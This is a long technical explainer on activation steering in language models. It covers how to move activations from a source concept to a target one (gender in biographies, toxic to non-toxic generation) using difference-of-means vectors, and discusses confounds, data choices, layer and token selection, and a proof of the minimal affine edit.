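# Steering language model activations from one concept to another: male to female, toxic to non-toxic

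## What it means to steer from one concept to another

Activation steering is a family of methods for changing a language model's behaviour by editing its activations, the intermediate values it computes between input and output. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the values set during training, and prompting changes its input, but steering leaves both unchanged. Its effect ends when the operator stops applying it.

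Steering from one concept to another is a narrower task. The input shows one property, the source concept, and the edit makes the model process the input as if it showed a different one, the target concept. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) applies the same mathematics to two different cases. In the first, a classifier predicts people's professions from short biographies. The edit gives men's biographies the same average internal representation as women's, so the classifier has less information about gender to use. In the second, a model writes text, and the edit steers the text away from toxic wording such as insults and threats.

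### Activations, and how far an edit reaches

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a fixed sequence of steps. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) illustrates these steps with a small example. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each an ID number, so "cat" might become 1777. A lookup table turns the ID into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. That vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feedforward step, which works on each token's vector separately. The layer adds the results of these steps to the vector it received. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program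 picks a token, such as "sleeps", appends it to the text and starts again.

An activation, written h, is the vector at one of these intermediate points, identified by its layer and token position. The smallest GPT-2 model, from 2019, has 12 layers. With one vector per layer and token, a ten-token sentence produces 120 activations of 768 numbers each.

Suppose someone edits the activation that leaves layer 6 at the fourth token. Layers 1 to 6 have already run at that token, so the edit doesn't affect their computation. It doesn't affect the first three tokens either, because in models that generate text, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Layer 7 takes the edited vector as its input at the fourth token, and the edit reaches later tokens through attention in layer 7 and every layer above. If it shifts the final probabilities enough to change which token comes next, that token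 becomes part of the input and affects all the text that follows.

The effect of an edit depends heavily on where in the model it is made. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) searched for vectors that would make the small GPT-2 write one particular sentence. They scored the output by its overlap with that sentence, with 100 being a perfect match. A vector added in layer 6 at only the first generation step scored 99.8. Vectors added at every step just before the final conversion to probabilities scored 6.7, which the researchers attributed to how little computation remains after that point. Singh and colleagues make their toxicity edit late, at the last hidden layer. An edit there can affect later text only through the token the model picks, and they repeat it at each generation step.

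### A concept as a labelling of texts

Singh and colleagues define a concept as a function φ that takes any text and returns yes or no. Toxicity is then whatever sorts texts into toxic and non-toxic. This is a thin notion of a concept, but it is enough for the method. It also means that changing the labels changes the concept. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) points to two research groups that both studied "gender". One turned masculine nouns into feminine ones, such as "king" into "queen". The other looked at bias in sentences about, for instance, a nurse. The two groups used the same name for different labellings, so an edit that works for the first may not work for the second.

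Each activation takes the label of the text that produced it. The researcher runs the source texts through the model, records one activation for each, and averages them to get the source mean, μ_s. The same procedure on the target texts gives the target mean, μ_t. In GPT-2, Singh and colleagues use the last token's activation because it is the only one computed from the whole text.

For example, in a toy model with two numbers per activation, the activations might average (2, 0) on the source texts and (0, 1) on the target texts.

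Averages hide how far individual texts stray from them. The covariance records this. For each source text, take the deviation from the mean, h − μ_s, multiply the deviations in every pair of coordinates, and average the products over all source texts:

Σ_s = E[(h − μ_s)(h − μ_s)ᵀ | source]

The result is a square table. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, which measures how widely it spreads. An entry off the diagonal is positive when two coordinates tend to be high together, negative when one tends to be high while the other is low, and zero when neither holds. In the toy example, the source covariance Σ_s is diag(4, 1), with 4 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The source texts therefore form a wide ellipse around (2, 0), with a standard deviation of 2 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second. The target covariance Σ_t is diag(1, 1), so the target texts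 form a round cloud around (0, 1).

The two clouds overlap. A source text one standard deviation to the left of the source average has a first coordinate of 0, the same as the average target text. So although the means and covariances describe the groups well, they describe single texts rather badly, and a method that relies on them will sometimes be wrong about a particular text.

### Adding, erasing and replacing

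People use "steering" for at least three aims, and the differences show up in what happens to the two averages.

Adding a target concept is the simplest kind of steering. The operator chooses a steering vector v and a steering strength α, then replaces the activation h with h + αv regardless of the preceding text. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, built such a vector for weddings. When they added it at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, more than 90% of completions were about weddings, compared with about 2% without the edit. This edit added a target concept without replacing a particular source concept.

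Concept erasure aims to edit activations so that no linear classifier can tell source from target better than chance. A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight, sums the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Belrose and colleagues proved in 2023 that erasure succeeds exactly when the two groups have the same average after the edit. Setting every activation to zero would achieve this but would also remove all other information, so erasure methods look for the smallest change that makes the averages equal. The standard solution, LEACE, leaves the overall average unchanged.

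Replacing a source with a target moves the source activations to where the target activations are, and leaves the target alone.

In the toy model, with equal numbers of source and target texts and the difference μ_t − μ_s = (−2, 1) as the steering vector at strength 1, the three aims give:

| Aim | Source average, initially (2, 0) | Target average, initially (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the target to every text | (0, 1) | (−2, 2) |
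| Erasing the distinction | (1, ½) | (1, ½) |
| Replacing source with target | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

Adding a steering vector to every activation overshoots, because it also moves texts that already express the target concept. Erasing the concept and replacing it with the target both give the two groups the same average activation, so a linear classifier can no longer tell them apart. The two methods differ only in where that average lies.

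Erasing gender is a reasonable approach for a classifier that predicts professions, because men's and women's biographies only need to end up together, and it hardly matters where. Singh and colleagues use toxicity to argue for replacing a concept instead. A model that has lost the distinction between toxic and non-toxic text still has to produce some text, and nothing in the erasure favours the non-toxic kind. They add that such a model could even produce toxic text at a higher rate. The size of this effect is hard to predict from theory, because this kind of erasure blocks only linear recovery, and later layers may still recover the distinction in some other way. Whatever the size, someone who wants non-toxic text needs to move the activations to a particular place, and erasure doesn't specify one.

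Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, also treat erasing and replacing as separate problems, and call replacing "concept switching". They distinguish a one-way switch from a two-way swap, in which the target texts also become source texts. In the toy model, the swap would send the target average to (2, 0). A swap would be a strange goal for toxicity, since it would also turn polite text toxic, but it makes sense when neither concept is preferable to the other.

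### Steering maps

A steering map is any function that takes an activation and returns an edited one. Most of the theory concerns affine maps, which have the form

f(h) = Wh + b

where the matrix W can stretch, rotate or flatten the cloud of activations and the vector b then shifts it. With W equal to the identity matrix, which changes nothing, only the shift remains, and b is a steering vector. Gaintseva and colleagues give two other simple cases, for a direction s of length 1. The product ⟨h, s⟩ measures how far h extends along s. The map h − ⟨h, s⟩s removes that component, which is a basic form of erasure. The map h − 2⟨h, s⟩s subtracts it twice and so produces a mirror image, with the component now pointing the opposite way.

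To replace a source with a target, Singh and colleagues apply the affine map to one group only:

f(h) = Wh + b if the text has the source label, and f(h) = h if it has the target label.

The second half protects texts that need no change. It also creates a practical difficulty, because a text that arrives while the model is running has no label. The operator therefore needs a gate, a rule that guesses from a text's activation whether the text counts as source.

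Braun describes a trade-off between flexible maps and simple ones. If the right correction is curved, a map more flexible than an affine one could represent it more closely, but many such maps will fit the same few hundred examples, and most of them will do badly on new text. A plain shift is easy to estimate but may be too crude. For activations of 768 numbers, a shift requires estimating 768 values, and a full matrix W adds another 589,824.

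### The assumption of linear directions

Steering of this kind assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space and that position along the direction reflects how strongly the concept is present. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes it as the basis of most steering methods. The assumption is needed because adding one fixed vector to thousands of different activations can only work if that displacement has roughly the same meaning wherever it starts.

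Braun thinks the strong version, that models represent every concept as a linear direction, is almost certainly false for transformers. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. The weak version, that models represent some concepts as linear directions, has plenty of support. Researchers have found linear directions for gender in Llama 2 7B, and for detoxification in several models from GPT-2-XL to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

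Still, "some concepts" is little help to someone working with a particular one. Lee and colleagues argue that the question only has an answer for a given model, layer, concept and data set, and their examples support this. GloVe word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test and under 30% in a larger one. In a small model that had learned the board game Othello, linear classifiers could recover whether a piece was black or white only 62 to 75% of the time. When researchers instead labelled pieces by whether they belonged to the player about to move, accuracy on the same model rose to 99%. Each new model also has a new activation space, so a finding from Llama 2 can't be assumed to hold for a 2026 model without checking.

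The proofs that training encourages linear structure apply to the last layer, just before the conversion to probabilities, but experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. For sentiment and detoxification, the effect of steering also peaks in the middle layers and then declines. Lee and colleagues list this gap between theory and experiment as an open problem.

Evidence of linearity has two further limits. A classifier may read a concept from the activations even if the model doesn't use that concept to produce its output, and steering along that direction will then do little. Only an intervention can show whether the model uses it. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) also notes that successful steering on familiar data is evidence only of local linearity, and any smooth function is approximately linear over a small enough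 region. For a steering vector to work on text unlike its training examples, the direction has to hold across the whole space, which is a much stronger claim.

### Where the method came from

The idea predates today's language models. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, worked with word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of context. They took the differences between ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he" and found that a single direction accounted for most of the variation among them. They then removed that direction from words that should be gender-neutral, such as "receptionist", and kept it in words such as "queen". The ten differences were not parallel, partly because words have several meanings. For example, "grandfather" can also be a verb, as in "to grandfather a regulation", but "grandmother"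 is not used that way.

*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) took an early step from removing a concept to reversing it. Its method pushes a representation across the decision boundary of each linear classifier in a series, so that they all assign it to the opposite class.

Subramani and colleagues applied the idea to text generation a year later. They averaged the steering vectors of 100 negative restaurant reviews and those of 100 positive ones, then used the difference as an offset from the source concept (negative) to the target (positive). "The desserts were very bland" stayed the same at strengths of 0.5 and 1, and became "the desserts were very tasty" at 1.5. In the other direction, a strength of 1.5 turned praise for a dish into repetitive text about its bitter taste. The method was slow because it had to find a steering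 vector for each sentence by gradient descent before averaging them.

Turner and colleagues computed a steering vector without the search. They ran the model once on "Love" and once on "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added the scaled difference while the model processed a new prompt. Li and colleagues had independently developed a similar method for making answers more truthful, and Zou and colleagues soon published a broader set of techniques called representation engineering. In 2024 Panickssery and colleagues published contrastive activation addition, which computes its vector from a data set of contrasting pairs instead of a single pair.

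By then, people were subtracting averages because it worked, with little theory to justify it. Singh and colleagues proved the same year that adding the difference between the target and source averages to each source activation is the smallest affine edit that moves the source average onto the target average.

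## Defining the source and the target, and collecting examples

The proof that adding μ_t − μ_s is the smallest edit takes the two averages as given. In practice, they come from two collections of text. If either collection is badly chosen, the edit is still the smallest for those averages, but the averages don't represent the intended concepts.

### Where the source concept enters

The source concept determines μ_s in the map and which activations the gate edits. Testing whether the edit succeeded also depends on the source concept, because the test requires inputs on which the unedited model shows it and a way to tell whether the edit removed it.

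Singh and colleagues define "toxic" in three ways in their toxicity experiment. Human labels on online comments define the source for the map. The gate treats an activation as toxic if it is closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic mean. The test uses Perspective API, which estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic. The three definitions probably give the same result for a death threat but may well give different results for sarcasm, so an edit that fits the training labels perfectly can still fail the test. Gender in the biographies is an easier case because the data set gives every biography a gender label, and a small neural network recovers that label from the activation 96.8% of the time.

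The toy example shows what a vague source does to the map. With the source mean at (2, 0) and the target mean at (0, 1), the steering vector is (−2, 1). Now suppose nobody has pinned down the source, and the operator subtracts the average of general text, (1, 0), instead. The vector becomes (−1, 1), and the angle θ between the two vectors follows from

cos θ = ((−2)(−1) + (1)(1)) / (√5 · √2) = 3/√10 ≈ 0.95

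which gives about 18 degrees. Adding (−1, 1) to the average source text lands on (1, 1), so the second coordinate is right and the first has gone only halfway. Doubling the strength lands on (0, 2), which fixes the first coordinate and spoils the second. No strength works, because the direction is wrong.

In a real model the angle can be much larger. In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) built several steering vectors for the same target word, each from a different source word. For "bank", the sources included "treasury", "lender" and "brokerage". The vectors for one target had cosine similarities of around 0.3 to 0.4, or angles of roughly 70 degrees. The vector built from "treasury" reliably turned "treasury" into "bank", but on prompts where the unedited model would have written "lender", it changed the output to some other neighbouring word.

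Randomly mixing up toxic and non-toxic examples harms the map less than padding the source pile with a third kind of text. Suppose a random 10% of each pile belongs in the other one. The toy means become (1.8, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.9), and their difference is (−1.6, 0.8), which is the correct vector at 80% of its length. A higher steering strength corrects for this. But if half of the source pile is really general text, its mean moves to (1.5, 0) and the vector becomes (−1.5, 1), which points in a different direction.

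Replacing the source mean with the general-text mean also makes the gate edit more target texts by mistake. If both toy clouds follow a normal distribution, a nearer-mean gate wrongly edits about 13% of target texts with the correct source mean and about 24% with the general-text mean.

To test the edit, Wang and colleagues use prompts that call for the target word, prompts that call for the source word, and prompts unrelated to either. Only the second kind shows whether the edit replaces the source, and writing those prompts requires naming the source first. Without a named source, an operator can measure only whether the target appears more often. The choice of judge also matters. In *Steering by Influence*, Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) had two automatic judges score the same unsteered model, Gemma 2 2B, on one set of prompts. A general language model rated 10.7% of the continuations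 toxic, while a classifier trained to detect toxicity rated 3.3% toxic.

### Matched pairs and labelled sets

A matched pair is two versions of one text that differ only in the concept, such as "He is a surgeon in Leeds" and "She is a surgeon in Leeds". An unmatched labelled set consists of separate texts, each with a label. Singh and colleagues use unmatched sets for both gender and toxicity. Their gender data are biographies from the web, with labels for gender and for 28 professions, and their toxicity data are comments from a public classification contest run by Jigsaw.

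Pairing makes no difference to the formula for the steering vector. For n pairs of activations sᵢ and tᵢ,

(1/n) Σ (tᵢ − sᵢ) = μ_t − μ_s

so the average of the differences is the difference of the averages. The benefit is in the data. If both versions of a text have the same topic, the topic cancels within each pair. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) describes this as a reduction in content confounding. Its unpaired example is SST-2, a set of sentences labelled positive or negative, with 67,349 in the training portion. At that size, accidental differences in topic average out. Systematic ones remain however many sentences there are, so if the negative sentences tend to be longer, length ends up in the vector.

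Pairs also let the researcher inspect the differences one at a time and discard the odd ones. Another way to estimate the direction from pairs is to take the first principal component of the differences, which is the direction along which they vary most. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) warns that this may not be the direction from source to target. If every rewrite changes the concept by about the same amount but changes the length by very different amounts, the first principal component will be the direction for length.

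Most published methods depend on contrasts, and *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) calls this an inherent limitation of the field. The two main formats for the contrasts are free-form text and multiple-choice questions with different answers. Braun notes that researchers often prefer multiple choice because it is easier to score and to make symmetrical.

The choice between matched pairs and a labelled set differs between the two worked cases. For gender, when the goal is fairness, a labelled set is the natural choice because the operator also wants to remove the things that go along with gender. Swapping pronouns in a biography is an easy way to make matched pairs, but it defines gender as pronouns, and a classifier can also pick up gender from a women's college or a fraternity. A vector built from pronoun swaps would leave the labelled groups with different averages, so a linear classifier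 could still recover gender.

In text generation, most features that correlate with toxicity are worth keeping. Toxic comments may be more often about politics or religion, for example, and a steered model should still be able to discuss those subjects. Matched pairs would help, but they are harder to write. Removing the insult from "your edit is wrong, you idiot" also shortens the comment, and a comment that is only an insult has no non-toxic version.

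### Confounds

A confound is any property other than the concept that differs between the two sets and so gets into the vector. Wang and colleagues list length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) adds topic and writing style, and warns that imbalances can remain even after researchers explicitly balance the data.

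Unintended differences between paired examples are easy to miss in a small example. Braun illustrates free-form sentiment pairs with a speaker who is happy because it is sunny and a speaker who is not happy because it is raining. The two sentences differ in sentiment, but also in the word "not" and in the weather. A vector computed from a few dozen pairs like that would partly represent the weather.

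Answer format causes a less visible problem. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studies a task with two possible answers, "entailment" and "contradiction". The researchers compare activations from the model's successful and failed runs, hoping to find a direction for better reasoning. But if nearly all the failures have the same correct label, the successes will mostly have the other. The resulting vector approximates μ_entailment − μ_contradiction, and adding it just makes the model favour one answer. According to the paper, this will happen in any two-way task where the failures concentrate in one class.

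The paper lists three remedies. The first is to balance the labels within each pile. The second is to remove from the vector the directions that the model's last step uses to produce the answer words. The third is to swap the labels in the question template so that each answer word appears equally often with each meaning. For the multiple-choice format, this means making "A" the target answer in half of the questions and "B" in the other half.

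When a data set has many classes, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* offers a way to partly correct for unwanted features after the examples are collected. It measures the target relative to the average of all the class means, where most methods use a single neutral class, and then suppresses directions in which the other classes also vary. This can reduce an unwanted feature that many classes share, but one found only in the target class, such as the style of an unusually long-winded author, would still look like part of the target.

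### Building contrasts automatically

Writing matched contrasts by hand is slow, and for a single word it isn't obvious what to write. Wang and colleagues automate this with a format borrowed from the word game Hangman. To steer from "treasury" to "bank", they prompt the model to guess a word from the clues *money, finance, teller, account*, and in a second prompt from *money, finance, bonds, reserve*. The shared clues keep the topic the same, and the others point to one of the two words. The program takes the difference between the activations at the last token of each prompt and averages these differences across prompt pairs.

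For each of 15 target nouns, the program looks up candidate source words in WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning. GPT-4o then keeps the candidates that belong to the same domain as the target and are easy to confuse with it, but are not synonyms. For each source-target pair, GPT-4o writes 500 pairs of clue lists, and four filters reduce these to about 130.

The researchers also removed each filter in turn and measured the effect on Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o judged the shift towards the target on prompts that suit the target word, giving a score from 0 (no shift) to 2 (a clear shift). Damage is the rise in perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so a larger rise means less natural text.

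| Filter | What it discards | Score without it | Damage without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | | 1.28 | 0.19 |
| Word rules | Lists that contain either word or a near-synonym, use fillers such as "thing", or differ in length by more than two tokens | 1.18 | 0.22 |
| Second GPT-4o check | Lists from different domains, or of unequal style and difficulty | 1.11 | 0.25 |
| Separability | Lists that a linear classifier can't tell apart from the model's activations | 0.84 | 0.34 |
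| Duplicates | Lists that share more than 85% of their tokens | 1.26 | 0.20 |

The separability filter matters much more than the others, and it is the only one that depends on the model being steered. The word rules and the GPT-4o check test whether two lists look like a good contrast to a reader, but the model may represent them in almost the same way.

The headline score of 1.28 needs careful interpretation because it comes from prompts where the target already fit well. On prompts that call for the source word, which test actual switching, the average was 0.66, where 1 means a partial shift. These scores ranged from 0.44 for "ambiguity" to 0.94 for "negligence". The score on unrelated prompts was 0.18, so the vectors had little effect on other text.

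Averaging the vectors from five source words raised the switching score to 0.79. The averaged vector also scored 0.59 on related source words that the researchers had not used to build it. Several related examples seem to define the source better than one word does, which fits with the 70-degree angles between the single-word vectors.

Wang and colleagues also tried clue lists on behaviour, choosing the source words by hand. To steer towards refusal, they used "comply", "explain" and "roleplay". The refusal score on harmful requests rose from 0.46 to 1.66 with clue lists, and to 1.36 with contrastive activation addition, which used multiple-choice pairs. On harmless requests, where refusing is a mistake, the score rose from 0.08 to 0.28 with clue lists and to 0.58 with multiple-choice pairs. This is consistent with multiple-choice pairs having more confounds, but the two methods differ in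 several other ways, and the researchers call the behavioural results preliminary.

### How many examples, and how much each should count

Published sample sizes vary widely. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, build each vector from 16 prompts. Wang and colleagues keep about 130 pairs of examples for each pair of words. Dixon and colleagues use about 700 sentences for each everyday object they steer towards, and 2,000 comments per class for toxicity.

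More data may add little if the map from source to target is simple. Dixon and colleagues compared 32 pairs of examples with 1,024 on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions with true and false reference answers. They made each pair by joining a training question to a true answer for the target and to a false answer for the source. One of their baselines, AcT, fits a separate scale and shift for each coordinate of the activation. Using 1,024 pairs instead of 32 changed the average probability that the AcT-steered model gave to true answers from 0.396 to 0.400 in Gemma 2 2B, and from 0.448 to 0.447 in Llama 3.2 3B.

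Sixteen prompts may be enough to estimate a shift, but estimating a full covariance takes far more. For activations of 768 numbers, the covariance matrix has 295,296 distinct entries, and its estimate has no inverse when there are 768 examples or fewer. Any map that has to invert Σ_s then fails or needs an extra step to keep the calculation stable.

Quality is a separate matter from quantity. An ordinary average gives a mild swear word and a death threat the same weight. Dixon and colleagues argue that this adds noise, especially for toxicity, which covers threats, sexism, racism and other things that share few words. They replace the plain average with a weighted one,

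μ_s = Σ wᵢhᵢ, with the weights wᵢ adding up to 1

and give more weight to the comments that do most to define the concept. In their toxicity experiment it is the source texts that get the unequal weights.

The weights come from influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if a given example had counted for more in its training. The procedure starts with triples: a neutral opening, a completion that expresses the concept, and one that doesn't. For giraffes, the opening describes someone looking out of a window at something elegant and tall, and the completions are "striding giraffe" and "soaring cloud". From these triples the researchers compute q, the average direction in which the model's weights would have to change to favour the concept completions. Each candidate text z then gets the score

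influence(z) = −qᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the model's prediction error on z, which describes how training on z would change the model's weights. The matrix G approximates how sensitive the model's predictions are to each change. Its inverse reduces the influence of changes that would disturb the model in general, and the small constant λ ensures that the inverse exists. A text scores highly if training on it would promote the concept without changing much else. The researchers compute the scores separately for each layer and convert them into averaging weights, using a temperature setting to control how unequal these are. In the middle layers, the weighted average of 1,000 comments carries about as much information as a plain average of 10 to 100 of them.

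Influence weights did help with toxicity. LinEAS, a method that learns its scales and shifts at all layers together, cut toxic output in Gemma 2 2B from 34.4% to 9.5% on the paper's main measure. Adding influence weights cut it to 1.8%, and accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, stayed at 52%. The gain was much smaller on RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of text openings, where toxic output fell from 4.1% to 3.4%.

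Weighting worked less well for everyday objects such as balloons and churches. Weighted AcT raised the share of Gemma's outputs that mentioned the object from 71% to 72%, but MMLU accuracy fell from 47% to 27%. Weighted AcT broke Llama 3.2 3B, and the object appeared in only 3% of its outputs. A concrete object may not have many weak examples to discount, so weighting would help little and still make the estimate noisier.

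Influence scores also take more compute than ordinary averages, since every candidate needs a gradient. Scoring each text by how far its activation lies along the plain difference vector takes less. The two rankings of texts had a correlation of only 0.32, so the methods pick different examples, but the correlation doesn't establish which method steers better for the compute it uses.

### Which activation to read

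A text has an activation at every token, so the researcher has to choose one or average them. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists the choice of layer and token position among the main ways steering methods differ. Contrastive activation addition uses the last token's activation at a single layer. Dixon and colleagues average over all tokens, although they complain that a few tokens can dominate such averages.

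Ye and colleagues tested this choice by holding the steering method fixed and changing only the texts and tokens the activations came from. They used three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and 20 targets. Eleven targets were things to mention, such as cats or coffee, and seven were moods or styles, such as anger or heavy emoji use. The other two were refusing to answer and talking nonsense. The steered models answered ordinary questions that didn't name the target, such as what helps when feeling stuck. An answer counted as a success only if it showed the target and was readable, so "cat cat cat cat" was a failure.

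For the emoji target, the prompt was a question preceded by an instruction to use many emoji, and the answer was full of emoji. The table gives the share of successes.

| Text | Token | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Last | 0.336 | 0.506 | 0.586 | 0.476 |
| Prompt only | Average of all | 0.164 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | Last | 0.060 | 0.210 | 0.473 | 0.248 |
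| Prompt and answer | Average of all | 0.231 | 0.527 | 0.521 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | Last | 0.078 | 0.241 | 0.330 | 0.216 |
| Answer only | Average of all | 0.119 | 0.193 | 0.281 | 0.198 |

The worst method on average is to collect texts that show the target and average the activations over them, which is what many people would try first. The best is to read the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins its answer. The scores in every row are inflated because Ye and colleagues report the best result over a range of layers and strengths. When they repeated the main comparison with those settings chosen on separate questions, reading the last token of the prompt still beat averaging over the answer by 20 to 29 percentage points.

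Their explanation is that the useful activations come from a model that is about to do something. Once the word "cat" has appeared, later activations record that a cat was mentioned, which is different from preparing to mention one. Style is a mixed case, because a model halfway through an angry answer is still preparing to write more angry text. That would explain why averaging over the prompt and answer together works fairly well, and even performs best in Qwen.

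To separate the two, they used 16 tasks in which the preparation ends once the answer appears, such as giving the opposite of a word. Activations read just before the answer steered far better than activations averaged over text that included the answer. In another test, they removed the "about to" direction from the vectors computed from prompts and answers together. Success fell from 0.521 to 0.305 in Gemma, with similar drops in the other models.

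Ye and colleagues also compared different choices of what to subtract. The activation just before an answer partly reflects the question and the opening words of the reply, which are unrelated to the target. To remove their influence, the researchers ran the same question and opening words without the instruction and examples that called for the target, then subtracted the resulting activation. They call this tail subtraction. For vectors built from averages in Gemma, success was 0.288 with nothing subtracted, 0.601 with ordinary contrasting examples subtracted, and 0.863 with tail subtraction. Tail subtraction also performed best in the other two models. In effect, it creates a matched pair whose two sides are identical from the final question onwards.

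But the study tests adding a target, and none of its prompts asked the model to turn one named concept into another. Ye and colleagues note that an earlier study of a few personality traits reached a different conclusion about source texts. The issue hardly arises for the biographies, because the profession classifier works on the activation of a finished text, so that is the activation to collect. It could matter a lot for toxicity, because Singh and colleagues fit their map on finished comments but apply it to unfinished text. They suggest this mismatch as a possible reason their method fell short of the best alternatives.

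Researchers usually choose the layer by trial and error. Each layer has its own means, so matching means at layer 11 requires the means from layer 11. Wang and colleagues tried every layer and settled on layer 11 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8 of 28 in Qwen 2.5 7B. For refusal and honesty, the best layers in Llama were slightly deeper, at 14 and 13. They also tried vectors from the lookup table before the first layer, but the score fell from 1.28 to 0.43 and the damage rose from 0.19 to 2.17. One of those vectors, meant to steer public reserves toward the financial sense of "bank", produced a river bank instead. Vectors from the table don't depend on context, so they can't separate the two meanings.

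### Checks before steering

The easiest way to check labels is to have two or more people label the same sample of texts independently. Raw agreement can mislead when one label is rare. If two people each call 10% of comments toxic, they would agree on 82% of all comments by chance alone. If they actually agree on 90%, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, which is mediocre. Wang and colleagues had three annotators judge steered outputs, and overall agreement was 0.74, with the most disagreement on abstract words such as "belief" and "ambiguity". Labels for training texts are likely to follow the same pattern. If people can't agree on which texts fit the source concept, narrowing its definition, for instance from "toxic" to "contains a threat", is better than collecting more examples.

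The researcher next checks whether a linear classifier can use the model's activations to tell the two sets apart, training it on 80% of the examples and testing it on the other 20%. A common score is the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random target text above a random source text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues discard contrasts that score below 0.70. A low score is a good reason to stop. A classifier can also score well by learning length or answer format, so a high score is weaker evidence than it seems. It helps to measure how well length alone predicts the label, and to train the classifier on some topics and test it on others.

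The remaining check is whether the unedited model can produce both concepts. Steering redirects abilities the model already has, so a model that writes poor Arabic when asked is unlikely to write good Arabic when steered. Wang and colleagues apply a version of this check to their test prompts, sampling five completions of each and keeping a prompt only if the intended word appears in at least three. The check matters as much for the source as for the target, because if the model almost never writes toxic text on the test prompts, the edit has nothing to correct. The model generates no text for the biographies, so the equivalent check there is to count the men and women in each of the 28 professions. If a profession has hardly any women, the data can't show how its biographies differ by gender.

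## Shifting activations by the difference in means

Once both collections of text have passed these checks, the procedure takes three steps.

1. Run both sets of texts through the model and average each set's activations at the chosen layer and token to get μ_s and μ_t.
2. Subtract to get the steering vector, v = μ_t − μ_s.
3. While the model processes new text, add v at the same layer to each activation that the gate counts as source, and leave the others alone.

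In the toy example v is (−2, 1), so a source activation at (4, 1) moves to (2, 2). It started 2 to the right of the source mean and 1 above it, and it ends at the same offset from the target mean. Every source activation moves by v, so the cloud keeps its shape.

The procedure needs no training. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) computed a vector for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 in under five minutes on one GPU. Fine-tuning the same model on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two GPUs.

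Editing several layers at once is a little harder, because an edit at layer 5 changes the input to layer 6, so averages recorded from the unedited model no longer match the activations there. In *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2025) therefore fit the edits one layer at a time. They fit the first layer's edit, run all the texts again with that edit in place, fit the second layer's edit, and so on. They found that this steers better than fitting every layer from the unedited model.

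### Why this is the smallest edit

Singh and colleagues consider all affine maps f(h) = Wh + b that act only on source activations and make the two group averages equal. Among these, they look for the map that moves activations least, measured by the average squared distance between h and f(h).

The target activations stay where they are, so the source average has to move to μ_t:

Wμ_s + b = μ_t

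Let d = f(h) − h be the displacement of a source activation. Its average is μ_t − μ_s whatever W is, because the condition above fixes where the average ends up. The average squared length of any random vector equals the squared length of its average plus its total variance, so

E[‖d‖² | source] = ‖μ_t − μ_s‖² + tr((W − I)Σ_s(W − I)ᵀ)

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. No choice of W affects the first term. The second is a variance, so it can't be negative, and it is zero exactly when

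WΣ_s = Σ_s

Singh and colleagues reach the same equation with Lagrange multipliers, a standard method for minimising a function under a constraint. If the source activations vary in every direction, Σ_s has full rank and therefore an inverse. Multiplying both sides of the equation by that inverse gives W = I, and then b = μ_t − μ_s.

In the toy example, the shift moves activations by an average squared distance of 2² + 1² = 5. Setting W to zero, which sends every source activation to (0, 1), also makes the averages equal, but the average squared distance is 5 + 4 + 1 = 10 because this removes all the variation among the source texts.

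If Σ_s doesn't have full rank, there are directions in which the source activations don't vary at all, and W can do anything there. The solutions are

W = I + X(I − P)

where P projects onto the directions in which the source activations do vary and X is any matrix. (The paper's appendix prints the product in the other order, which doesn't satisfy WΣ_s = Σ_s in general.) All of these maps treat the source examples identically, since each example differs from μ_s only in directions that W leaves alone. They disagree about new activations.

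Suppose the toy source covariance were diag(4, 0), so that every source text had a second coordinate of 0. The plain shift would then send a new text at (2, 1) to (0, 2), but another solution could send it anywhere. The same ambiguity arises whenever there are no more source examples than coordinates. The identity is then the sensible choice for W, because the data give no reason to choose another.

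The argument also applies to maps that aren't affine. Any function that moves the source mean to μ_t, even a neural network, displaces activations by μ_t − μ_s on average. Its average squared displacement is therefore at least ‖μ_t − μ_s‖², and only a constant shift reaches that minimum.

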